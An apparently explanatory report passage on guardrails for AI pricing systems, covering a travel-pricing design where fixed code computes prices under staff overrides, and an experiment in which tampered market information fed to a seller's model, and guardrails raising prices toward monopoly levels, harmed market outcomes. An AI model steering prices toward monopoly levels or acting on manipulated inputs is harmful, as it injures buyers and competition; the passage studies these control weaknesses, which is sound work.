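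A stricter design does not let the language model calculate prices. In the travel-pricing system described in *Natural-Language Policies to Executable Decisions* (2026), the model only extracts information from orders and policies and chooses between set options, and a fixed program calculates the price. Before a policy goes live, it must pass a series of automatic checks, and staff can override the system at three stages. The model therefore cannot make up a price, but the price will still be wrong if the model chooses the wrong option and nobody notices.

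Lee and Park's experiment shows that a market can go badly wrong even when prices stay within a guardrail's limits. When someone tampered with the market information that one seller's model received, the guardrail kept that seller's price within its limits, but profits across the market could still fall far below the competitive level. In another test, adding the guardrail raised profits from well below the competitive level to about 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The guardrail combined written instructions with fixed checks, so the experiment can't show which caused the increase.

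The permitted range of $1.00 to $2.50 contained both the competitive price and the monopoly price, so the fixed checks allowed either. A ceiling below the monopoly price, about $1.93, would have excluded it, but the owner would have had to give up the extra profit.
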